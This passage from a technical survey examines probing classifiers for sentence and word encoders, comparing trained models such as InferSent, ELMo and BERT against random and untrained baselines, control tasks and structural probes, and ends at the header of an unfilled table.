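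Redundancy within the sentence cannot fully explain the result for subject number. The subject has the sentence's most common grammatical number in only 75.9% of test sentences, so a probe that always answered with the most common number would score 75.9. The bag of vectors scores 82.1, so the probe must also use something else, most likely verbs that agree with the subject, such as "is" and "are". English verbs don't agree with their objects, and for object number the bag of vectors scores 79.8, barely above the 78.7 that the most common number would give.

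The word-count scores are similar to or higher than those of the encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained from random embeddings, but a comparison across papers supports only a loose conclusion. The Naive Bayes classifier uses every word, while the probe on those encoders uses a single vector that compresses the whole sentence. The encoders also learned from different data, and the probes differ, so the difference between the scores can't be attributed to inference training.

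### Three ways to build an encoder without training it

Wieting and Kiela set out to get as much as possible from pretrained vectors without training an encoder at all. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and three kinds of random encoder, and trained only the classifier on top. The simplest encoder is a "bag of random embedding projections", or BOREP. It multiplies each word vector eᵢ by one random matrix W and pools the results:

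h = pool(We₁, We₂, …, Weₙ)

Pooling takes either the average or the maximum across words in each dimension. W is a D × d matrix, with d = 300 and, in most of the experiments, D = 4,096. Its entries are drawn uniformly from the range −1/√d to 1/√d. This encoder ignores word order because it applies the same W to every word and pooling gives the same result in any order.

The second is a BiLSTM with random weights:

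h = pool(BiLSTM(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ))

The third is an echo state network, a simpler recurrent network whose designers always intended its recurrent weights to stay random. With A and B as random matrices, f as an activation function and b as a constant, its state after word i is

h̃ᵢ = f(Aeᵢ + Bhᵢ₋₁ + b)

hᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ₋₁ + αh̃ᵢ

where α sets how much of the old state the new one replaces. Wieting and Kiela left out b and did not experiment with carrying over part of the old state, which amounts to setting α to 1. They ran the network in both directions and pooled the states.

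It is easy to see how word order gets into such a network without training. Take f to be the identity, one of the two options they tried, and start from a state of zero. After three words the state is

h₃ = Ae₃ + BAe₂ + B²Ae₁

Each word's contribution is multiplied by B once for every word that follows it, so the state depends on word position, and swapping the first two words changes it. Wieting and Kiela scaled B so that its largest eigenvalue had an absolute value between 0.4 and 1. When that value is below 1, repeated multiplication by B shrinks a word's contribution, so the state depends mostly on recent words. The name "echo state" refers to this fading.

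### Cover's theorem and the size of the vector

A random encoder can also raise a probe's score by adding dimensions to the vector. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why. If N points are scattered in D dimensions and each gets one of two labels at random, a flat boundary can separate the labels perfectly about half the time when N is around 2D. That is about 600 points in 300 dimensions and about 8,200 in 4,096 dimensions. So a nonlinear map into a higher-dimensional space tends to make a classification problem easier for a linear classifier, even if the map is random and contains no information about the problem.

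"Nonlinear" matters here. If BOREP takes the average, and ē is the average of the word vectors, a linear probe with weights u computes

u · (Wē) = (Wᵀu) · ē

A linear probe with weights u on the average after projection by W is equivalent to a linear probe with weights Wᵀu on the original 300-dimensional average, so the projection makes no new boundary possible. It can still affect how easily the classifier finds a good one. Cover's argument applies only if the encoder takes the maximum instead of the average or sets negative values to zero, and Wieting and Kiela tried both.

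With GloVe vectors, a random projection from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raises the tense score from 83.7 to 86.3, subject number from 78.0 to 81.5 and object number from 76.6 to 79.3, without any encoder training. Comparing a trained 4,096-dimensional encoder with a 300-dimensional average would wrongly attribute these gains to training. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend using as the baseline either a random projection of the same size as the trained encoder or an untrained version of the encoder.

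Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, make the same recommendation for practical classification tasks such as sentiment. They trained Word2Vec vectors of increasing size and averaged them. Scores rose with size, quickly at first and then more slowly, and some well-known trained encoders had little or no advantage over averaged vectors of the same size. They attribute the advantage of larger vectors to logistic regression and advise repeating each evaluation with a small neural network.

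In Conneau and colleagues' paper, all versions of one architecture produce vectors of the same length, so vector length does not affect the comparison between trained and untrained BiLSTMs. But the bag of vectors has only 300 dimensions, so some of the untrained BiLSTM-max's 3.7-point lead over it on subject number may be due to longer vectors.

### Random encoders against InferSent and SkipThought

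Wieting and Kiela compared their random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) is a BiLSTM with max pooling, trained on inference data. SkipThought was trained on a collection of books to predict the sentences before and after a given one. Wieting and Kiela trained their own copy of InferSent on GloVe vectors, so it has the same embeddings and number of dimensions as the random encoders.

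| Task | GloVe average (300) | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | 87.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject number | 78.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Object number | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Sentence length | 60.5 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
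| Tree depth | 32.0 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Top-level phrases | 62.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Inverted clauses | 53.8 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Odd word out (SOMO) | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

On tense, InferSent is 3.1 points better than the average of GloVe vectors, 0.5 better than the random projection and 0.2 better than the random LSTM. Nearly all of its apparent advantage disappears once the baseline has the same size and architecture. On subject number, its lead over the same three baselines shrinks from 6.8 points to 3.3 to 0.8. The drop from 3.3 to 0.8 comes mostly from recurrence, which lets the random network encode some information about each word's position.

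Wieting and Kiela count word content, tense, subject number and object number as tasks that mostly depend on picking up certain words, because the random projection does well on them without access to word order. On word content, the random projection beats every other encoder, including both trained ones. Recurrent networks, trained or not, seem to make it harder to recover which words were in the sentence because they mix the words together.

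The results differ when the probing task depends on word order. The average and the random projection perform at chance when the task is to detect two swapped words, while the untrained echo state network scores 62.9, 5.6 points better than InferSent. For inverted clauses, the random LSTM is 9 points better than the random projection, and inference training adds only 2.7 more. So a good part of the word-order information that a probe finds in InferSent also requires no training, because it comes from the recurrent architecture.

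SkipThought has a clearer lead, beating the best random encoder by about 6 points on the probing tasks for swapped words, inverted clauses and top-level phrases, and by 2 to 4 points on those for tense and number. This fits the idea that training helps most with what static embeddings lack. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because SkipThought uses different, older word embeddings and 4,800-dimensional vectors, and it was trained on books, the source of the probing sentences.

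The two papers' results on inference training differ in one respect. In Conneau and colleagues' results, the untrained BiLSTM-max beats the inference-trained one by 5.1 points on subject number, while in Wieting and Kiela's results the trained network is ahead by 0.8 points. Vector size may explain the difference. Conneau and colleagues also trained larger encoders on inference and found that their probing scores rose with size, so a network with 4,096 dimensions may have less need to discard information that its task does not use. The choice of probe does not explain the difference, since Conneau and colleagues found an even larger gap with logistic regression. Both papers support the conclusion that inference training adds very little about tense and number to pretrained embeddings. It is less certain that inference training removes information, and this may be true only of smaller encoders.

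Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, ran the same ten tasks on publicly released encoders. They tested no untrained encoder, but their results agree with the earlier ones on tense, where an average of fastText vectors scored 87.4 and InferSent scored 86.7. InferSent, whose vectors are almost fourteen times as long, scored higher on subject number, 84.5 to 80.7.

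### An untrained network that detects odd words

On SOMO, Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM-max scores 73.3, while Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, also with max pooling, scores 49.7, which is no better than guessing. This gap is much too large for vector size to explain. Human judges reached 81.2. The task is hard because the replacement word forms pairs with its immediate neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs, so one usually has to understand the sentence to notice that something is wrong.

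Conneau and colleagues also found the score surprising. They reasoned that position could not help, since the replaced word can be anywhere, and concluded that BiLSTM-max "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". A prior here is a tendency an architecture has before training. If they are right, an untrained network can add semantic information absent from the word vectors, so it is not a neutral baseline.

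An appendix to Wieting and Kiela's paper offers a more mundane possibility. Networks process sentences in batches, and all sentences in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with zeros. Suppose a seven-word sentence shares a batch with a nine-word one. If max pooling runs over all nine positions, and the largest real value in some dimension is −0.2, the result is 0 instead. In a batch of seven-word sentences, the same sentence would have kept its −0.2. (The appendix describes the longer sentences as the ones affected, but this must be a slip, because the longest sentence in a batch needs no padding.)

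The sentence vector then depends on which other sentences are in the batch. The first version of InferSent worked this way. According to the InferSent instructions, the second version removed the zeros because they were "inconvenient when embedding sentences outside of their batches".

Wieting and Kiela found that the zeros were related to the labels, so they did more than add noise. The standard evaluation toolkit sorts sentences by length before batching them. In a set of customer reviews, 59% of the sentences were padded with zeros, and 82% of those were positive, although length itself was not correlated with the label. A random LSTM scored 84.0 on these reviews when it pooled over padding and 78.7 in the main experiment. The appendix gives no cause for the imbalance. It would arise if the toolkit also ordered sentences of equal length by label. A batch containing two lengths would then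 begin with the last sentences of the shorter length, which would all have the same label, and only those sentences would need padding.

The same thing may have happened with SOMO. The appendix doesn't settle this, because it tests five practical classification tasks and none of the probing tasks, but several of the published SOMO scores look like an artefact of pooling. Seven of the eight versions of BiLSTM-max, six trained in different ways and one untrained, score between 73.2 and 73.6. The eighth, trained on inference, scores 62.1. BiLSTM-last, which does not take a maximum, never scores above 55.6. Seven such different encoders are unlikely to have the same semantic ability to within half a point, but a leak could give them similar scores. If something in the vectors revealed the label of 47% of the test sentences and the probe guessed the rest, it would score about 73.5.

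In the same paper, the convolutional network, which also takes a maximum, scores 73.3 to 73.5 after three of its seven kinds of training, but only 61.4 without training. Encoders measured in other papers score well below 73. Perone and colleagues measured 55.8 for InferSent and 54.7 for SkipThought. Their best result was 59.2, for ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on 5.5 billion words. A score of 73 would make an untrained network about 14 points better than ELMo at noticing that a word does not belong.

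In Conneau and colleagues' own comparison with human judges, the untrained network must have scored below its reported 73.3%. Of the sentences that both had evaluated, 52% were modified and 48% were originals, but the network called 83% modified. It could have been right on at most 69% of them, by correctly identifying all of the modified sentences (52%) and being right about every sentence it called original (17%). The sample may have been unusually hard for it. But its score would also be expected to drop if its success depended on the batches, because the researchers had put these sentences into new batches.

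But padding, as the appendix describes it, seems too rare to explain the whole gap. The probing sentences have 5 to 28 words, so there are 24 possible lengths, and when software sorts the sentences by length, at most 23 batches can contain more than one length. With 64 sentences per batch, the setting in the InferSent instructions, those batches would hold at most 1,472 of the 10,000 test sentences. Even if padding revealed the label of every sentence in them, a probe that guessed the rest would score about 57. A score of 73.3 would require batches of at least 200 sentences, and Conneau and colleagues do not report their batch size. Their untrained BiLSTM-max also scored only 78.2 on the customer reviews, which is close to Wieting and Kiela's result without padding and well below the 84.0 with padding.

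The padding explanation is plausible but unproven. The choice of probe cannot account for the gap, since the untrained BiLSTM-max scores 73.0 with logistic regression. Different word vectors are an unlikely cause, because averages of either set score close to chance. Conneau and colleagues' network has two layers, and its random weights may have had a different range, but neither difference would obviously make it better than ELMo at detecting odd words. A simple test would be to encode the SOMO sentences one at a time, so that none needs padding, and retrain the probe.

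Until someone does this, the SOMO score is poor evidence that untrained architectures have a prior for meaning. A weaker version of the claim about priors still holds, because the echo state network and the random LSTM detect swapped words and inverted clauses better than a random projection can, and the recurrence formula shows why. But the size of this effect is uncertain. Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM-max scored 70.6 on swapped words, against 55.2 for the random LSTM, and whatever raised its SOMO score may have raised this one too. On tense and number, the two untrained networks differ by less than 3 points, so the case that pretrained embeddings account for most of those scores does not depend on what explains the SOMO score.

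## Language modelling against translation, with an untrained network as the baseline

The untrained encoders discussed so far all received pretrained word vectors. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared an untrained network with networks trained on four different tasks, and initialized the word vectors randomly in all of them. Pretrained embeddings therefore contribute to none of the scores. The comparison includes both cells in the bottom row of the four-cell design, where Ravichander and colleagues reported only the trained encoder.

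### The same sentences for every task

Zhang and Bowman trained two-layer BiLSTM encoders on four tasks: predicting the next word (language modelling), translating English into German, generating a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought) and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). All four used one million or five million English sentences from the same English–German corpus. For the tasks that need no translations, they also added other English text to train on up to 63 million sentences. For language modelling, they trained a forward and a backward network separately and joined their vectors, because a network that has already read the next word learns nothing by predicting it.

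Every network, including the untrained one, started with weights and word vectors drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the software's default. Zhang and Bowman describe probes on the untrained word vectors as learning to "memorize and classify the random vectors". Subtracting the untrained network's score from a trained network's score therefore removes what the architecture and the probe contribute. The difference is the effect of the training task on the word vectors and the encoder together, whereas Conneau and colleagues' experiments measure the effect on the encoder alone.

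### Scores by layer and by number of labels

The probes predicted each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, and its supertag in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which specifies what the word combines with. In "The teacher praised the students", the supertag of "praised" is (S\NP)/NP, which means that it combines with a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. There are 1,327 supertags, and choosing the right one usually requires context.

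Each probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and received the vector of a single word from one layer of the network being probed. The full training set for part of speech had 39,832 sentences, or about 950,000 labelled words. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes on 10% and 1% of the sentences. As a simple baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data, regardless of context.

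| Network | Vectors probed | Part of speech: all labels | 10% | 1% | CCG: all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most frequent tag per word) | – | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Untrained | Word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Untrained | First layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Untrained | Second layer | 90.5 | 85.0 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 71.8 | 54.4 |
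| Translation | Word vectors | 90.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| Translation | First layer | 95.9 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Translation | Second layer | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 77.3 |
| Language modelling | Word vectors | 90.3 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Language modelling | First layer | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Language modelling | Second layer | 96.6 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |

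The trained networks in the table learned from five million sentences. The translation network has attention, which gives it access to each source word as it translates. A second untrained network with different random weights scored within 1.1 points of the first throughout.

With all the labels, the best layer of the language model beats the best layer of the untrained network by only 2.9 points on part of speech and 7.2 on supertags. Its lead over the translation network is much smaller, at 0.6 and 0.4 points. The claim in the paper's title is based on margins of this size, from one training run per network. They are consistent, though, and the language model trained on one million sentences (96.4 and 92.5) also beats the translation network trained on five million. Zhang and Bowman mention a possible reason that has little to do with syntax: a language model makes a prediction at every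 word, as the probe does.

Earlier work on translation encoders found that part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. The untrained network shows the same pattern, with 93.7 for the first layer and 90.5 for the second, so the architecture alone may produce it.

### How random vectors identify words

A random word vector contains no grammatical information, but a probe can identify the word from it. If the entries of two 500-dimensional vectors are independent and centred on zero, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, about 0.045. Each word's vector is therefore almost at right angles to any other word's, and a probe can learn to respond to one word with little effect on its response to others.

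Suppose "report" occurs 40 times in the probe's training data, 30 times as a noun and 10 times as a verb. The probe learns to answer "noun" whenever it receives the vector for "report". If the test sentences have the same proportions, it will be right three times out of four, as often as a table of each word's most frequent tag. The probe gets all its grammatical information from the labels, which is why it scores 90.2 with untrained word vectors, close to the table's 89.9.

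Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, found a similar result with fixed random vectors in a different English corpus. A probe trained on about 204,000 labelled words tagged 83% of test words correctly. In Tamil, a probe trained on only 6,329 labelled words tagged 68% correctly. Pimentel and colleagues point out that learning tags from random vectors would require training data that cover the whole vocabulary.

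The untrained first layer scores 3.5 points higher than the word vectors on part of speech and 13.8 points higher on supertags, because a recurrent network mixes information about the neighbouring words into each vector. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn that "report" after "the" is a noun and "report" after "to" is a verb. Zhang and Bowman proposed that their probes memorised such configurations of words.

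To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, such as the one two places earlier, from a single vector. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. Every trained network did worse than the untrained ones. In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant ones.

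Zhang and Bowman conclude that trained encoders contain real syntactic information, since they do better than untrained ones at tagging but worse at identifying neighbouring words. The inference is reasonable, but the test leaves out the neighbours that probably help most with tagging. Words such as "the" and "to" occur far more than 1,000 times in a corpus of this size, so they were not possible answers. A trained encoder could preserve these words well while losing information about rarer ones.

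### What changes when labels are scarce

With 1% of the sentences, the probe trains on about 9,500 labelled words. Many test words never occur among them, and the random vector of an unseen word contains no information about its tag. On part of speech, the first layer of the untrained network falls from 93.7 to 74.5, while the language model's first layer falls only from 96.2 to 94.0. The untrained first layer now scores below the network's own word vectors, because a word's contextual vector differs from sentence to sentence and the probe needs more examples to recognise it.

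With all the labels, the word vectors of the language model and the untrained network score almost the same, 90.3 and 90.2. With 1% of the labels, they score 89.1 and 79.1. Language modelling had placed words with similar grammar near one another, as Word2Vec and GloVe do, so the probe could tag words that it had never seen labelled. This advantage disappeared when the probe had labels for nearly every word. With 1% of the labels, the language model's total lead over the best untrained vectors is 14.9 points, about two thirds of which is already present in the word vectors. That share counts as an effect of language modelling here, because the word vectors started out random.

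The amount of labelled data can reverse a ranking. On supertags, the autoencoder without attention, trained on five million sentences, scores 83.7 with all the labels, below the untrained network's 85.4. With 1% of the labels, it scores 68.7 and the untrained network scores 60.9.

Probe accuracy thus measures how much a probe can eventually learn from the vectors when it has many labelled words, and how easily it can learn it when it has few. Claims about what a network learned in training usually concern ease, which is a reason to use few labelled words. But with only 9,500 labelled words and 1,327 supertags, many supertags will be rare or absent in the probe's training data, which probably explains part of the language model's fall from 92.6 to 83.0. Large probes also need more data, as *On the data requirements of probing* notes, so a low score may reflect a poorly trained probe. It is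 safer to report scores for both the trained and the untrained network at several amounts of data.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine such a series into one number. They imagine sending the labels to someone who has the vectors. The sender transmits a small first block without any prediction, then both sides train the same probe on it and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on until all the data have gone across. The total length in bits is

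L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | their vectors)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well from early on and the code is short.

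### Control tasks and selectivity

The untrained network shows how far a probe can get without a trained encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead measure how much a probe can memorise from the very vectors under study. For each word type v, they draw a label C(v) at random, in proportion to how common each tag is, and give this label to every occurrence of the word. The probe then trains on these labels as it would on real ones. Its selectivity is

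selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose the random assignment tags "report" as a preposition, both in "They report the news" and in "The report is late". Neither the word's context nor its meaning helps to predict this tag, so the probe has to recognise the word and remember its label. If a probe gets 9 of 10 test words right with real tags and 8 with random ones, its selectivity is 10 percentage points, and it may have memorised most of its real answers too. A probe that gets 9 and 5 right has a selectivity of 40 points.

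Hewitt and Liang ran this test on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two larger probes tag real text almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Zhang and Bowman used a probe of this size, which helps explain why their untrained network did so well with all the labels. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 12 on random ones. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off some of its inputs and units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

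The control task detects memorisation by the probe, but not grammar that was already in pretrained word vectors. Such grammar raises selectivity because it helps the probe predict the real tags but not the random ones. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's pretrained word vectors, which are built from each word's spelling, through an untrained BiLSTM. A linear probe on the output scored 96.3 on real tags, with a selectivity of 20.6. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset every weight of the language model GPT-2 to random values and found a selectivity of only 3.1 with a linear probe. The models and data differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if most of the 20.6 points came from the pretrained vectors.

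Researchers still use the method, and they usually interpret its results as showing only whether a representation encodes a property. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random part of speech in this way, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That interpretation may well be right, regardless of which training put the property there.

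*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in a word, argues that it needs no control task because its probes train and test on different words. This split does prevent the probes from succeeding by memorising labels, but it does not rule out pretrained embeddings as the source of the information they find. The same is true of the unseen verbs in Conneau and colleagues' tense task.

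### Objections to random labels

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. A probe with two layers scored 69.6 on random tags with the pretrained model and 45.7 after they reset its weights. The score on random tags therefore also depends on how easily the probe can recognise words from the vectors, so two networks can differ in selectivity even if they encode the same information about grammar.

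Pimentel and colleagues object to how control tasks label words. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. This removes ambiguity, which is much of what makes tagging difficult, and leaves a task that looks little like language. To show how trivial the task is, they use a "probe" with no learned parameters, which looks up each word's label in the training data and gives any new word the most common label. If 3% of test words are new and the most common label covers 13% of words, its accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%.

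The lack of ambiguity in the random labels does little harm when the control is used to measure memorisation. If a word's random label varied between occurrences, no probe could predict the variation, and the control would only contain more unavoidable errors. But the lack of ambiguity causes a problem when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, because the two tasks have different maximum accuracies. A probe that receives the same vector for every "love" must get some real tags wrong, but it could get every random tag right for words it has seen.

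Voita and Titov's results show that subtracting accuracy on random tags from accuracy on real ones can be misleading. With a large probe on ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, accuracy was 93.7 on real tags and 96.3 on random ones. Selectivity is −2.6, as if the vectors contained nothing useful about part of speech. But the real tags took 173,000 bits to send and the random ones 302,000, so the probe learned the real tags from far less data. Pimentel and colleagues' objection therefore matters most for static word embeddings, where ambiguity cannot be resolved. One could bring the two accuracy ceilings closer by giving each word the mix of tags of a randomly chosen word of similar frequency, so that "love" might be an adverb 80% of the time and a preposition otherwise.

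They also ask "why should we punish memorization?", since people learn words partly by memorising them. The most accurate probe is the right choice for their purpose, which is to estimate how much information about the tags a vector contains. But the question here is what an encoder learned from translation or language modelling. Tags that a probe memorised came from the people who annotated the probe's training data, so they are not evidence about the encoder's training, even if they are useful for tagging.

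## Syntax in ELMo and BERT: trained context against random context

InferSent and the other sentence encoders above took their word vectors from earlier systems such as GloVe or fastText. ELMo and BERT, two language models released in 2018, learn their own. In ELMo, a small convolutional network turns the spelling of each word into a vector, and two BiLSTM layers above it learn to predict the next word and the previous one. BERT looks up each word or word piece in a table of vectors and passes the vectors through 12 or 24 transformer layers, which learn to fill in hidden words and to predict whether one sentence follows another.

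The lowest layer has no access to the rest of the sentence, so researchers can probe it as an embedding baseline. Because language modelling trained this layer too, the comparison can test only whether the upper layers learned to represent sentence structure. For a stricter test, researchers give the upper layers random weights, which removes what these layers learned but keeps the trained word vectors and the architecture.

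### Distances in a parse tree

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. John Hewitt's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food", in which "chef" is one link from "was". "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links from it in the tree. Given the distance between every pair of words, one can rebuild the tree, except for the direction of its links, by joining the words that are one link apart.

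Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between a model's word vectors match distances in the tree. The vectors must also record much besides syntax, so the probe learns a matrix B that picks out the relevant part of the space. For the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words in a sentence, the squared distance is

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

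The probe uses the same B for every sentence and chooses it to minimise

Σ_sentences (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d_T is the number of links between two words in the true tree. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning join all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. The main score is the percentage of true links that this tree contains, ignoring direction and punctuation. A similar probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree, from the squared length of Bh.

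This probe is much more restricted than a neural network. B can rotate, stretch or discard directions in the space, but it cannot combine the vectors of several words.

Three of the baselines start from ELMo's layer 0. The first probes it directly. The second, Decay0, replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence, where a word d places away has weight 1/2ᵈ. The third, Proj0, runs the layer 0 vectors through a BiLSTM with random weights and as many dimensions as ELMo's layers. Another baseline links each word to the next in a chain. All the scores come from newspaper sentences in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed text.

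| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Correlation with tree distance | Correct root (%) | Correlation with tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average (Decay0) | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random BiLSTM (Proj0) | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
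| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Layer 0 does worse than the chain because it contains no information about position. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so the distance between them is zero whatever B is. The predicted tree therefore links them, although a real parse tree never would. Word identity is more useful for predicting depth. Layer 0 finds the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and some verbs are nearly always the main verb.

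Averaging fixes the problem with position. In a long sentence, Decay0's averages for two neighbouring words share two thirds of their weight, while those for words four places apart share a quarter. Neighbours therefore have similar vectors, and the predicted tree is close to a chain. The random BiLSTM does 8 points better than Decay0. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees depart from a chain mostly in simple ways.

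The share of ELMo's score that this baseline accounts for depends on the starting point. The percentage of correct links rises by 50.2 points from layer 0 to ELMo's first trained layer, and random context accounts for 33.0 of those points, or 66%. But much of that rise only brings the score up to what a chain of neighbours achieves. Measured from the chain, random context accounts for 10.9 of 28.1 points, or 39%. For finding the root, where a chain is useless, it accounts for 10.1 of the 32.2 points above layer 0, or 31%. The trained layer clearly leads on all four measures, so training did make the trees easier to recover. However, the abstract's statement that the required transformation exists for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines" makes the contrast sound sharper than it is in these numbers.

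The table contains no random version of BERT. BERT-large beats Proj0 by up to 22.7 points on correct links and 25.7 on finding the root, but its word vectors and architecture are also different, so we cannot attribute all of that lead to what its upper layers learned.

### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) asked which kinds of information a model's context layers add to its word vectors. Their method, edge probing, uses a probe that labels one or two marked stretches of a sentence from the vectors for those stretches alone. In "The teacher praised the students", for example, the probe might receive the vectors for "praised" and "the students" and have to identify the students as the ones praised. Anything it uses about the other words must already be in those vectors.

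The lexical baseline trains the same probe on layer 0. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the probe finds. For ELMo, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all three layers and learns the weights for each task.

| Task | ELMo layer 0 | Full ELMo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 |
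| Type of phrase (constituents) | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| Grammatical relation to the head word (dependencies) | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| Semantic role | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 |
| Same referent (coreference) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 |
| Average over all ten datasets | 75.4 | 84.4 | 9.1 |

The average also includes two datasets on properties such as whether a participant in an event is aware of it, where the gains were 4.7 and 1.0 points. It also includes a set of difficult pronouns, where ELMo scored 0.8 points below its own word vectors. Tenney and colleagues conclude that context helps more with syntax than with meaning. They also point out that a gain can be small because the starting score was high. For example, the 6.3-point gain on part of speech removes 66% of the errors.

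The lexical baseline also affects the comparison between ELMo and CoVe, an encoder trained to translate English into German that takes GloVe vectors as its input. ELMo beats CoVe by 6.3 points on average, but ELMo's layer 0 beats GloVe by the same margin (75.4 against 69.1). Context adds almost the same amount to both models, 9.1 points in ELMo and 9.0 in CoVe. These averages combine tasks with different results, as context adds more to ELMo on dependencies and more to CoVe on constituents. CoVe's weaker word vectors also leave more room for improvement. Still, ELMo's overall lead is not evidence that its upper layers learned more from language modelling than CoVe's did from translation.

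### How much random context recovers

To separate the architecture from its training, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced every weight above it with random orthonormal matrices. An orthonormal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so that

(Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x · y

and multiplying by Q leaves lengths and angles unchanged. An ordinary random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, which can make information harder to recover. The LSTM's nonlinear steps still distort the vectors, but the random matrices themselves destroy as little as possible.

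This random ELMo did significantly better than the lexical baseline. Overall, the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement, which leaves less than 30% for random context. The paper shows each task's scores only in a chart.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on seven of the tasks and published the accuracies. The last two columns of this table give the random layer's gain over layer 0 as a share of the trained layer's gain, one in accuracy and the other in bits saved when sending the labels with their online code.

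| Task | Layer 0 | Random first layer | Trained first layer | Share of accuracy gain | Share of bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
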